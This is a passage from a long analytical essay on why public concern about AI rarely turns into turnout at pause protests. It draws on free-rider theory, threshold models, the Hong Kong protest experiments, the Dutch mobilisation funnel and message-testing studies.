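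Asking people whether AI is moving too fast also doesn't measure whether they would spend a Saturday protesting about it. Theusch feared for his own livelihood and could picture driverless lorries on the interstate, so the threat did not feel distant to him. But he told the reporters, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." The Future of Life Institute found that a majority of Americans expected someone to build superhuman AI. This gives some independent support to da Rui and Fournes, who blame small protests partly on a belief that nothing can stop AI, although people who expect superhuman AI may not think protest is useless.

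Some respondents may form an opinion only when a pollster asks for one. People who have never considered a moratorium will usually still answer a question about one with whatever comes to mind, and they could answer a slightly different question differently an hour later. The overlap between supporters of a pause and supporters of slow development in the Future of Life Institute's survey looks like an example. Jerusalem Demsas, who edits The Argument, said in the discussion of Jain's poll that public opinion on AI was still forming and that nothing about it was stable.

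The best polls are also American, but the largest marches for a pause took place in London. Americans' answers are a reasonable guide to the people who might march in San Francisco, but a much poorer guide to those who might march in Britain, where the political parties, newspapers and news were different.

Weak opinions can become strong quickly, however. Jain compared public opinion on AI with opinion on abortion before 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* and ended the constitutional right to abortion. He said polls had shown for years that Americans opposed such a ruling, but they gave little idea of how badly it would hurt Republicans until the court made it.

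## Theories of why people who agree do not protest

Only about one in 450 of the Bay Area adults who share PauseAI's fear and priorities marched in July 2026, according to a rough estimate from Jain's poll. Social scientists have two long-standing explanations for why the rest did not. They may have judged that one more marcher would make no difference, or been waiting for other people to go first.

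### The free-rider problem

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that unless a group is small, or something forces its members to act or rewards them for it, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act" for the interest they share. Scholars before him tended to assume that groups would act whenever all their members stood to gain, according to Ostrom's *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*. Everyone would get an AI pause, including people who never marched for one, so each person can leave the marching to others.

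According to this argument, a self-interested person goes to a protest only if p × B is greater than C. Here p is the chance that their presence changes the outcome, B is what that change is worth to them, and C is what they give up by going.

In an invented example, a Londoner would pay £20 for the train to a march and values a free Saturday at £40, so C is £60. She values a pause at £1 million (B) because she thinks it might save her life. A march of 1,000 people has one chance in 100,000 of bringing about a pause, and each marcher supplies an equal share of that chance. Her share (p) is one in 100 million, so p × B is one penny. Even if a pause were worth £1 billion to her, p × B would be £10, half the train fare, and she would stay home. If a pause were worth £1 million to her, her presence would need about one chance in 17,000 of deciding whether it happened to justify the trip.

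One marcher may contribute less than an equal share of a protest's effect, because a newspaper would report 1,001 marchers the same way as 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes the same point about air pollution, where nobody would notice if one person polluted less. Governments respond with laws that force people to pollute less, but campaigners cannot force anyone to march.

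Olson's argument may also explain how voters can think extinction likely and still rank AI low as an issue. Greater danger raises the benefit of a pause, but that gives a person little more reason to act when their own chance of bringing one about is tiny.

The argument is weak because it assumes the Londoner is selfish. If she cares about other people even slightly, the result can reverse. There are about eight billion of them, and if she values a pause for each at one millionth of what it is worth to her, their combined benefit adds 8,000 times her own. One penny becomes £80, and she should go. But this conclusion is also uncertain, because nobody can estimate p to within a factor of a hundred. If p is really one in 10 billion, the £80 falls to 80 pence.

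Free riding also can't explain why AI marches are smaller than others. Tommy Robinson's supporters had the same reason to stay at home in September 2025, and up to 150,000 of them came to London. Olson's argument could account for the difference only if marching for a pause required more of marchers, achieved less or gave them less in return.

### Duty, enjoyment and belonging

People have reasons to protest that do not depend on whether the protest succeeds. Lecture notes on Olson from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two motives that his comparison leaves out. People may act because they think the action is right, whatever the result, or because they identify with a group and want to do their part. Many also enjoy the day or like their friends to know they went.

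If D stands for all these rewards, a person goes when p × B + D is greater than C. In the Londoner's case p × B was a penny, so D has to be worth nearly £60. Turnout then depends much more on how worthwhile the day itself feels than on how much is at stake, though people may feel a stronger duty to act against a greater danger.

A small survey of protesters in Hong Kong suggests that people march both because they expect political change and because activism is part of their identity. For *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues surveyed 59 people in 2017 who had joined the city's annual pro-democracy march. Twenty-eight had believed the march would produce political change, and 27 said that being politically active was an important part of who they were. Respondents could give more than one reason. Everyone surveyed had marched, so the results don't show whether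 people who stayed at home lacked the same motives.

Protests for a new cause offer fewer social rewards. Someone going to a union march or a Pride parade will probably meet friends there and knows roughly what the day will be like. Most people who worry about AI know nobody who has been to a protest about it. Unions and churches can bring members who already know each other, but a two-year-old campaign group has to help its supporters get to know each other.

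### The cost of being seen

Some sympathisers would rather not be seen at a march. The London marcher who worried about being "a +1" for an attack on billionaires did not object to the demand for a pause, but marching meant appearing to endorse everything else on the placards.

Fear of embarrassment probably weighs most on people who know the subject well. A researcher who wants a pause can gain standing among colleagues by writing a policy report, whereas carrying a placard about human extinction may make the same colleagues doubt their judgement. Employees of AI companies might also worry that someone will photograph them outside their own office, or call them hypocrites for still working there. California law protects employees' political activity, but their colleagues may still think less of them for it. The number of AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition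 was several times the total turnout at the San Francisco march in July. Signing takes a minute and the petition asked for less than the marchers did, so embarrassment is only one possible reason for the difference.

Being seen at a protest can also attract people who want to show their commitment, and going to a tiny protest shows more commitment than joining a crowd of a million. Whether this helps or hurts them depends on what their friends think of the cause.

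### Thresholds

The embarrassment shrinks as the crowd grows, because nobody looks eccentric among 50,000 people. One person's decision therefore depends on how many others go. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled the consequences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must join before that person will. (The thresholds in Miller's account of PauseAI UK's growth are amounts of evidence about AI.) Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting and walking out of a dull lecture too.

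Granovetter described 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. The two crowds are nearly identical, but Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

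Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r has joined so far, a share F(r) will have joined at the next step, and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the thresholds spread around the average) of 12, the crowd stops at about four people, and with 13 almost everyone joins. The slightly wider spread gives a few more people very low thresholds, which is enough to keep the crowd growing.

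Chance also affects whether a crowd acts. Granovetter supposed that crowds of 100 form at random in a large city where people's thresholds for joining a riot run evenly from 0 to 99 per cent. In 37 per cent of these crowds nobody starts a riot, and in another 14 per cent one person starts and nobody follows. So more than half of the crowds produce at most one rioter, although everyone in them would riot if enough others did. He concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a crowd does, and thought his model would be most useful where most people favour an action that nobody takes.

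Protests for an AI pause seem to stay small because many supporters would march only if they expected a large crowd. Suppose 50 Londoners would march however few joined them, 250 more would march if they expected at least 50 others, and another 20,000 would march if they expected 5,000. The crowd would stop at 300, and the 20,000 would stay home. If a union brought 4,700 members, the crowd would reach 5,000 and all 20,000 would join. Neither a poll nor a head count would reveal beforehand that these people would join a larger march, because a poll would record only that they supported a pause and a head count would miss them.

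Granovetter also considered how friends affect the decision to join. In his example, someone who will join once half the crowd has joined sees that 48 people out of 100 have. If 15 of that person's 20 friends in the crowd are among the 48, and each friend counts double, the 48 feels like 52.5 per cent and the person joins. But when he added friendships to his simulations, the crowd that had stalled at one rioter rarely grew beyond five or ten, and the crowd that had reached 100 usually fell short of it. Telling supporters to bring their friends may therefore help less than it seems to.

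The threshold model is hard to test, since nobody has measured the thresholds of people who want an AI pause, and some set of thresholds will fit any turnout. Unlike people at a riot, most people decide whether to join a march before they can see the crowd. They have to guess its size from the last march, the publicity or their friends, so researchers could test the model by changing those guesses and recording who comes.

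### The Hong Kong experiment

Cantoni and colleagues ran that test around the march of 1 July 2016 in Hong Kong. A week before the march, they asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go and what share of the other students in the survey they thought planned to go. The true share was 17 per cent. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students this figure and reminded them of their guesses. Two weeks after the march, they asked all the students whether they had gone. The analysis covers the 1,234 students who completed all three surveys and had grown up in Hong Kong.

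Learning the figure led students who had guessed too low to raise their forecast of how many would march by about 4.5 percentage points, and those who had guessed too high to lower theirs by about 9.5. It also made the first group less likely to march and the second more likely, the opposite of what we would expect if people were waiting for others to join them. The head counts below are calculated from the percentages and group sizes that Cantoni and colleagues published.

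| Guess before the march | Marched, not told the true figure | Marched, told the true figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | −2.1 points |
| Too high | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) | +6.4 points |

Combining both groups, Cantoni and colleagues estimated that each extra percentage point of expected turnout cut a student's own chance of marching by about half a percentage point. They warned against taking this figure too literally, because the information also changed some students' guesses about the march's total size.

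Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, so the results depend on a few people's decisions. The difference of 6.4 points among students who had guessed too high would have been 3.7 if three more of those not told the forecast had gone. The evidence that a higher forecast kept people at home is weaker, since chance alone would produce a difference as large as 2.1 points between 5 and 10 per cent of the time. But the students who guessed too high and those who guessed too low are separate samples, and their turnout moved in opposite directions, as free riding would predict. The results are also hard to explain by students telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. A student who took the 17 per cent as a hint to march would have been more likely to go, or to claim to have gone, after hearing that more people than expected were going.

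Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons why people may stay at home when they expect a bigger march. First, a march may need a certain number of people to have an effect, and those who expect it to reach that number without them can free ride, as Olson described. More altruistic students did march more, even after accounting for their political views. Second, the students thought the authorities were more likely to use force against a bigger march. Third, marching in a small crowd is stronger proof of a marcher's convictions. Among the marchers, those who had learned that turnout would be lower than they had thought had friends with stronger anti-authoritarian views, which fits a wish to impress those friends. Cantoni and colleagues call the evidence for all three reasons suggestive.

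The experiment rules out theories in which a larger expected crowd can only bring more people out, such as Granovetter's model. Small crowds could still put people off. The smallest 1 July march between 2003 and 2015 drew 17,000 people, so the students were not deciding whether to join a protest of a few dozen. Hong Kong's movement was also more than a decade old and familiar to every student, and Cantoni and colleagues expect people to wait for others more often when a protest is a one-off. The same person might well avoid a march of 50 out of embarrassment, join one of 5,000, and skip one of 500,000 because it already had enough people.

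Of the three reasons, the fear of a crackdown hardly applies to a legal march in London or San Francisco. The wish to prove commitment does apply, and it could be strongest when protests are tiny. Cantoni and colleagues cite a theory in which people gain most honour from a worthy act when few others do it, so growth from a low base makes the act less attractive to them. The first AI protests may have drawn many such people. To recruit others, campaigners need to know whether the prospect of a larger crowd attracts more people than it deters when a protest has a few hundred marchers, and nobody has run the experiment at that size. PauseAI regularly advertises its next protest as the largest yet, an approach that relies on people wanting company.

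A later experiment suggests that even a small march can be useful. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students indirect incentives to attend a protest. Those who went because of the incentives were more likely to attend another protest a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. If that holds for AI, the hardest step is the first protest, and getting people who already worry to come once may matter more than persuading people to worry more.

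### Conditional pledges

If many sympathisers are waiting for a large crowd, organisers could ask them to promise to march on the condition that enough others promise too. If too few people promised, nobody would have to march, so nobody would risk standing in a group of 30. Stop the AI Race asks the AI companies for the same kind of conditional promise.

The best-known pledge of this kind for an AI march is tied to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. According to the pledge page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, the march would take place in Washington, demand an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence, and go ahead only if 100,000 people pledge. The organisers chose a high target because they think small marches "can send the wrong message". They aim to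 give at least a month's notice, unless an emergency has pushed the count past the target. If too few people pledge, they will put their effort into something else.

The counter stood at 711 pledges in about February 2026, when the page's designer appealed for more in *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March*. By the end of May it had reached 1,056, and 1,896 people had signed up for notifications. At that rate of about 100 new pledges a month, it would take about eighty years to reach the number needed for the march. The designer hoped that passing 1,000 would make the march look possible and lead more people to pledge, each encouraging others, as in Granovetter's chain. The May count came before the September warnings, so it can't show whether they increased pledges.

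Barely a thousand people signed the pledge, even though a pledge removes the risk of a poor turnout. This is some evidence against the theory that sympathisers are only waiting for others to join them. But the organisers had not promoted the page much, and most of the people who might sign had surely never seen it.

Readers who replied to the appeal gave other reasons for hesitating. One objected to promising to attend on an unknown date, because even with 30 days' notice they could make fewer than half of all days. Several objected to the page's flat prediction that everyone on Earth would die, since someone could doubt this and still want a treaty. Another said they would drop everything and fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but probably not for one of 10,000, which would still be ten times the highest count for any AI march so far.

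The designer and the readers also disagreed about how large a march to aim for. One reader argued for a march of 10,000 in San Francisco first, and pointed to Moscow in 2011, where a rally of 50,000 to 100,000 against electoral fraud led to another of up to 200,000 once people saw that it was safe to go. The designer answered that a march of 10,000 would take about as much work as one of 100,000, since both would require recruiting far beyond the existing AI safety community and calling in favours from famous people, which he would rather do once. He added that the Moscow movement started with a far larger crowd than pause campaigners could hope to gather. Another reader mentioned Greta Thunberg, whose school strike for the climate began with one 15-year-old, but conceded that people don't hear about the lone strikers whom nobody joins.

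Pledges do not remove free riding. Until the target is met, each pledge helps to reach it and takes almost no effort. Once 100,000 people have pledged, each of them can reason that 99,999 others are coming, and a similar belief kept Hong Kong students at home. People can also break their pledges. In Hong Kong, 17 per cent of the surveyed students planned to march and 3 per cent did. A drop of that size would turn 100,000 pledges into about 18,000 marchers. A far larger share of the people who register for PauseAI UK's protests attend, but they sign up for a known date in their own city.

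### The 3.5% rule

Many activists have adopted the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's "3.5% rule" for how large a crowd has to be to win. It is the claim that no government has withstood a challenge from 3.5 per cent of its population at a single peak event, such as one mass demonstration. In Britain that would be about 2.4 million people, some 2,400 times the highest count for PauseAI's march in November 2026. In the United States it is more than 11 million. Chenoweth's team estimates, according to Harvard Kennedy School, that 2 to 4.8 million Americans joined the No Kings protests of 14 June 2025, which were among the largest in the country's history. Even the upper figure is under 1.5 per cent of the population.

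The rule comes from campaigns with a different purpose. According to an overview by the Commons Library, an online collection for activists, Chenoweth and Maria Stephan first analysed 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all of which sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. They counted a campaign as a success only if it achieved all its goals within a year of its peak, largely through its own actions. Those campaigns could win by making a country ungovernable or by persuading soldiers and officials to change sides. A campaign to pause AI needs a working government to pass a law and sign a treaty, so soldiers refusing orders would not help it.

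Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the rule a description of past movements and warns against treating 3.5 per cent as a target. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed after drawing more than 6 per cent of the population, and most nonviolent movements that succeeded never reached 3.5 per cent. Organisation and momentum may matter as much as numbers, and often come first. The campaigns in the data took place before anyone knew of the rule, so nobody can tell whether it will hold for movements that aim for 3.5 per cent. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) also questions the data, which depend on accounts of very different movements, written in many languages and kinds of media.

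*Social movements and the (mis)use of research* criticises the climate group Extinction Rebellion for basing its strategy on the 3.5% rule, although most of the evidence concerned autocratic governments. The rule holds that a nonviolent movement succeeds once 3.5% of the population actively takes part.

The rule also does little to explain the gap between opinion and turnout. Chenoweth regards a huge crowd as a sign that many more people sympathise. The pause campaign has many sympathisers but draws small crowds, so its organisers can't assume that sympathy will produce turnout. Even 11 million Americans in the streets would press only their own government, while the treaty that PauseAI wants also needs China's signature.

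## Surveys that follow people from agreement to attendance

The Hong Kong students already knew about their city's annual march, so the researchers could not measure how many sympathisers stay at home because they never hear of a protest or nobody invites them. Two Dutch social scientists, Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema, had tried to measure this in the 1980s, when opposition to nuclear missiles was about as common in the Netherlands as support for slowing AI is in America now.

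### The Dutch peace demonstration of 1983

In 1983 the Dutch peace movement called a national demonstration against NATO's plan to station American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. Klandermans and Oegema surveyed a sample of the population and published the results in 1987. Seventy-four per cent opposed the missiles and 4 per cent marched, according to *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join movements.

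The two researchers split the loss into four steps, called the mobilisation funnel. People have to agree with the cause, hear about the event from the campaign or someone they know, want to go, and then get there, which illness or a shift at work can prevent. Accounts of the study commonly say that 59 of every 100 people were reached and 10 intended to go, but *Micromobilization* gives figures only for the first and last steps.

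| Step | People left out of 100 | Share of the previous group lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the cause | 74 | 26% |
| Reached by the campaign | 59 | 20% |
| Intended to go | 10 | 83% |
| Went | 4 | 60% |

On these figures, the Dutch movement reached four-fifths of its sympathisers but lost the most people at the next step, when five in six of those it had reached did not want to go to the march. Those who wanted to go tended to know others who were going and to think the march would achieve something. It was enough to believe that it would push the Dutch government to work against the nuclear arms race, even if it did not stop the missiles. Someone who thinks nothing can stop AI might likewise accept that a march could push the British government to ask for talks.

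Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) explain in *Patterns of Mobilisation* that posters, stalls and advertisements reached more people than friends did, but knowing someone who planned to go motivated people far more. They add that nobody took part whom the movement had failed to target. This is close to true by definition, since people can't go to a march they know nothing about, but it does mean that even people who feel strongly about a cause won't attend if the campaign doesn't reach them.

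The survey relied on memory, and people who cared about the missiles were more likely to remember a poster about them, so it may overstate how much being reached mattered. With 4 per cent marching, even a sample of 1,000 would have contained only about 40 marchers. The Dutch result is also a very high standard for any campaign. Between 2002 and 2010, only 6 to 7 per cent of people in 16 European countries said they had joined a lawful demonstration about anything in the previous year, according to Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*. The Dutch peace movement drew more than half that share to a single event.

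### People who mean to take part and don't

Oegema and Klandermans later followed people who had said they would sign a petition against the same missiles. *Micromobilization* reports that several months on, 18.2 per cent had changed their minds, and 14.8 per cent of the rest did not sign. In all, about 30 per cent of those who had agreed did not sign, although signing takes only a minute. Both groups were less committed to the campaign than the signers. Those who changed their minds also lacked support from the people around them, while the other non-signers had little contact with anyone who had signed.

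The best-known study of people who withdrew is about a far more dangerous campaign, the Freedom Summer of 1964, when civil rights groups brought volunteers, many of them white students from the North, to Mississippi to register black voters. Two decades later, the sociologist Doug McAdam used the application files to compare 720 people who went with 241 who applied but did not go. All of them had agreed with the cause and volunteered, so he could study the step from volunteering to going almost on its own. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and closer ties to others who were going.

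In a later analysis of 1,068 applications, McAdam found that an applicant's place in activist networks predicted participation better than the strength of their convictions, according to *Soc 924*, a University of Wisconsin reading list on networks and protest. The volunteers also had unusually free summers. According to *Micromobilization*, 22 per cent had full-time jobs, most of them as teachers on holiday, and 2 per cent were parents. But because everyone in the files had applied, McAdam could not learn why far larger numbers of Americans who supported civil rights never applied.

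Miller says a large share of PauseAI UK's members had never campaigned for anything before. He regards this as a strength because it makes the group look less like the usual protesters, but McAdam's evidence suggests it should lower attendance somewhat. The effect may be small, since ties to other volunteers presumably matter more when volunteers risk being beaten or killed than when they spend two hours walking through central London.

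| Action | How people had committed themselves | Share who followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch demonstration, 1983 | Told a survey they intended to go | About 40% |
| Dutch petition | Told a survey they would sign | About 70% |
| Freedom Summer, 1964 | Applied to volunteer | About 75% |
| Hong Kong march, 2016 | Told a survey they planned to go | At most 18% |
| PauseAI UK march, February 2026 | Registered online | About two-thirds |

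People who had done something to sign up were much more likely to follow through than people who had only answered a question, except with the petition, where the action was easy. A poll asking Britons whether they would march about AI would therefore probably overstate turnout several times over, and PauseAI UK's registrations are a better forecast.

### Being asked

In *Process and Protest*, Schussman and Soule (2005) used the American Citizen Participation Survey, a large survey of how US citizens take part in politics, to test three explanations for why individuals protest. People may have few commitments that stop them, such as jobs and children. They may be unusually interested in politics. Or they may belong to organisations and networks through which someone can recruit them. Using logistic regression, which estimates how much each characteristic changes the probability of an event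 while holding the others constant, they found that being asked to protest was one of the main predictors.

By 2014, researchers regarded being invited by someone you know as a key reason for joining a protest. *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) examines who does the inviting, which earlier research had neglected.

The invitation may not have to come from a close friend. *Soc 924* notes that Chaeyoon Lim, who analysed the same American survey in 2008, found little evidence that close ties recruit activists better than loose ones. Ties formed in civic associations did recruit protesters better than other ties. If Lim is right, a campaign for an AI pause would gain more from recruiting a few members in each union branch or parish council than from asking supporters to bring their close friends.

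None of these surveys proves that an invitation causes anyone to march, because organisers don't invite people at random. They start with people they know, as Klandermans points out, and a sensible organiser then asks whoever seems likely to say yes. People who marched also have more reason to remember being invited. Schussman and Soule could account for interest in politics, but a survey can't record everything an organiser notices about a person.

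However, a march can grow far beyond its organisers' contacts when the news spreads word of it. On 15 February 2003, people in many countries marched against the coming invasion of Iraq, and researchers surveyed the marchers in eight of them. Half had no ties to the organisers, meaning they neither belonged to an organising group nor knew anyone who did. In Britain and the United States the share was 62 per cent, according to Walgrave and Klandermans. They also cite Belgium's White March, then the biggest demonstration in the country's history, which was publicised mostly by newspapers and broadcasters. Many of those 62 per cent may still have come because a friend asked them, since a friend with no link to the organisers would not have counted as a tie.

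### The same steps for an AI march

Applying the Dutch steps to PauseAI's London march on 21 November 2026 requires several guesses. Britain has about 55 million adults, so if 30 per cent want a halt, as in Quinnipiac's American poll, that is 16.5 million people. Foot reported in mid-September that "tens of thousands" had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in recent days, after the warnings about rogue AI agents.

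| Step | People | Where the figure comes from | Share of previous group | Dutch share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 16.5 million | Guess: American opinion applied to Britain | 30% | 74% |
| Reached | 30,000 | Guess: one value for Foot's "tens of thousands" | 0.2% | 80% |
| Intended to go | 1,500 | Guess: assumes two-thirds of those who registered came, as in February | 5% | 17% |
| Went | 1,000 | Upper limit of the counts | 67% | 40% |

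On these numbers, the campaign reached one sympathiser in 550, and one in 30 of the people it reached marched. In the Netherlands, about one in 15 of those reached marched. PauseAI UK would then be about half as good as the Dutch peace movement at turning contacts into marchers, but the share of sympathisers it reached would be more than 400 times smaller. Reaching people is still the bigger shortfall against the Dutch rates under less favourable assumptions. With 90,000 sign-ups and only 400 marchers, the campaign would have reached one sympathiser in about 180, and one in 225 of those reached would have marched.

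But sign-ups are a poor measure of how many people a campaign reached. Someone who signs up has already heard of the campaign and liked it enough to act, whereas a Dutch respondent only had to have seen a leaflet. Suppose that 5 million British sympathisers, an invented figure, had seen the November march mentioned beforehand. The campaign would have reached 30 per cent of its sympathisers, but only one in 5,000 of those would have marched. The steeper drop would be among people who knew about the march and did not want to go. The head counts can't settle which account is right, because they don't show how many people knew about the march.

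The true figure was probably well below 5 million, because people could read that AI researchers fear extinction without learning that there was a march from the BBC to Downing Street on a particular Saturday. The march also took place nine weeks after the sign-ups that Foot reported, long enough for some people to lose interest, as many Dutch petition supporters did. Others on the list must live hours from London.

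The Dutch comparison is also unfair to PauseAI in one respect, because the peace movement had a mass organisation to carry its message. In some places local groups recruited the marchers, and where those were weak, countercultural networks did. Klandermans distinguishes between campaigns that use existing networks, such as churches, unions and parties, and campaigns that build their own, which takes longer. PauseAI has mostly built its own. Klandermans notes in *Consensus and Action Mobilization* (2022) that sympathisers are easy to find when they all live in one neighbourhood or work for one company, but people who worry about AI are spread across many places and employers.

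### Asking the people who stayed at home

A national poll in the week after a march could give a partial answer. If 30 per cent of British adults want a halt, a sample of 2,000 would include about 600 sympathisers. Around 180 of them would have known about the march if the 5 million figure is right, but only about one if the campaign reached nobody beyond its own list. A poll could detect a difference that large even with a badly worded question.

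Sociologists carried out a fuller version of this survey near Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where an accident in March 1979 led more than 150,000 people to leave their homes temporarily. Residents formed a group to stop the plant from restarting and to monitor the clean-up. According to *Micromobilization*, Edward Walsh and Rex Warland found that only 13 per cent of the people who agreed with the group's goals took part, and they asked the others why. The most common answer, given by 26 per cent, was that they had not known the group existed. Another 8 per cent said nobody had invited them. The group had therefore failed to reach about a third of the sympathisers who did not take part, even though the danger was concrete and nearby.

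Family and personal concerns kept 18 per cent away. Only 5 per cent said they had left the work to others, although *Micromobilization* classes all the non-participants as free riders. Five per cent felt politically powerless, and 4 per cent doubted that the problem was serious. These answers are not fully reliable, because "I was busy with the children" sounds better than "I assumed someone else would do it". But people probably wouldn't invent the excuse that they didn't know about a local group.

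PauseAI UK could put the same question to the people on its list who did not come in November. It would learn more by telephone than by email, since people who ignored the invitation would probably ignore an emailed questionnaire too. Before its next march, it could also run an experiment in which volunteers phone a random half of the list and the other half gets only the usual email. If many more of the phoned half came, that would be strong evidence that being asked causes people to march, which the American surveys could not provide.

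Nobody seems to have published a survey of AI protesters, and the evidence about them comes mainly from reporters' conversations with a few marchers. Such a survey would not be difficult. Researchers at other demonstrations approach every fifth person, for example, or count along the rows of a moving march. *Selection and response bias* (Walgrave and Verhulst, 2011) lists studies in which most people agreed to talk. Face-to-face interviewers at five protests against global economic institutions and similar targets got answers from 89 to 98 per cent of those they approached, with samples as small as 86. The survey of the 2003 Iraq marches, which relied partly on questionnaires returned by post, had a response rate of 47 per cent.

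Such a survey would show who had asked the marchers to come and whether they had protested before. It could not explain why other people stayed at home, a limit Walgrave and Klandermans acknowledge in their own data. The results would also depend on where interviewers approached people. In Italy in 2003, interviewers questioned people on trains to Rome, many of whom had travelled with an organisation. Almost three-quarters had ties to the organisers, compared with half across all eight countries. Interviewers who stayed close to PauseAI's banner in London would also question too many people with ties to the organisers.

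## Experiments on distant harms and identifiable victims

In the 1983 Dutch survey, five in six of the people the peace campaign had reached did not want to march. If most people who hear about an AI march don't want to go either, the message may be part of the reason. Many campaigners suspect that human extinction is too abstract, distant and total to move people, and that messages about lost jobs or harmed children would draw bigger crowds. Researchers can test this by showing different messages to different people and comparing what they think and do afterwards.

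### Why extinction might leave people unmoved

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the most detailed case for this view and name three psychological barriers.

Mortality avoidance is the tendency to push away reminders of death. According to terror management theory, a message that reminds people of death makes them defend their self-esteem and hold on to their existing beliefs, so they play it down or reject it. A slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might therefore catch people's attention and then lead them to dismiss the warning.

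Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate the growth of anything that keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, and most people's guesses fall far short. Forecasts of sudden danger often depend on AI systems building better AI systems, each faster than the last, so they sound far-fetched to someone who extends recent progress in a straight line. Highly educated people make the same mistake, even when they know about the bias.

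People tend to remember information better when they can connect it with their own lives, which is called the self-reference effect. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and the nearest reference points are films such as *The Terminator*, which may lead audiences to think the danger is fictional.

Trippenbach and colleagues took all three barriers from research on other subjects, and they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the barriers apply to AI. One of the best-known experiments in terror management theory also failed to replicate when 21 laboratories repeated it for *Many Labs 4* (2022). In the original experiment, thinking about death had increased Americans' preference for an author who praised their country over one who criticised it.

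In the post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a tech founder attributes a different third barrier to the same paper, which is that stories that move people need a victim to rescue, and extinction leaves no survivors to root for. The idea is common, and psychologists have tested a version of it in experiments on charity.

### The example of nuclear war

Nuclear war was also abstract and threatened to kill nearly everyone, yet the nuclear freeze campaign filled Central Park in 1982. Trippenbach and colleagues address this objection in a footnote about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, which they think influenced opinion and policy. They answer that every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions of people remembered burning cities from the Second World War. Anti-nuclear campaigners could appeal to those memories, but AI campaigners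 have nothing similar.

This answer is only partly convincing. It covers personal experience but does not explain why the fear of death did not keep people away from Central Park. Memories of bombing also explain the Dutch demonstration better than the American one, since nobody had firebombed New York and every American under 36 in 1982 had been born after the war. The film can't explain the crowd either, because it came out the following year.

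A more important difference is that the missiles already existed and everyone knew what they were for. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and people use current AI systems for everyday tasks like writing emails. Someone could reasonably doubt that AI will be able to kill everyone, but nobody doubted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city. The nuclear marches are therefore good evidence that no danger is too terrible or widespread for people to protest against, but they don't show that people will march against a danger they find hypothetical.

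Climate campaigners faced a similar problem, because the worst effects of warming lie decades away. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, describes both AI and climate change as "things which are too terrifying to contemplate". Climate campaigners made the problem more tangible by linking it to harms people already noticed, such as traffic pollution.

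### Effects on opinion

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about the dangers of AI on 1,063 American adults to find out which would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four random messages and chose the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked only fourth.

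This method is good at ranking messages, but it can't measure how well any of them works. One theme has to come last, even if all six would get people to protest or none would. With only three messages per theme, one weak message can pull down a theme's average. Mental health scored badly largely because of a message about a chatbot therapist who made someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

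The ranking also describes the average American, but a march needs only a small minority. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that people already working on AI safety are unusual because they can face the subject of extinction and act on it. If 1 per cent of the public were like them, the average would hardly change, but London alone would have tens of thousands of potential marchers.

Extinction messages can change people's minds, at least when the audience has chosen to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote, and matched 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised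 it and 20 per cent lowered it. Afterwards the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 per cent. The study had no comparison group, and people who go to a Harvard talk about extinction are not typical, so the size of the shift is weak evidence of how the public would react. But the newcomers did not reject the message, although mortality avoidance would predict that they would.

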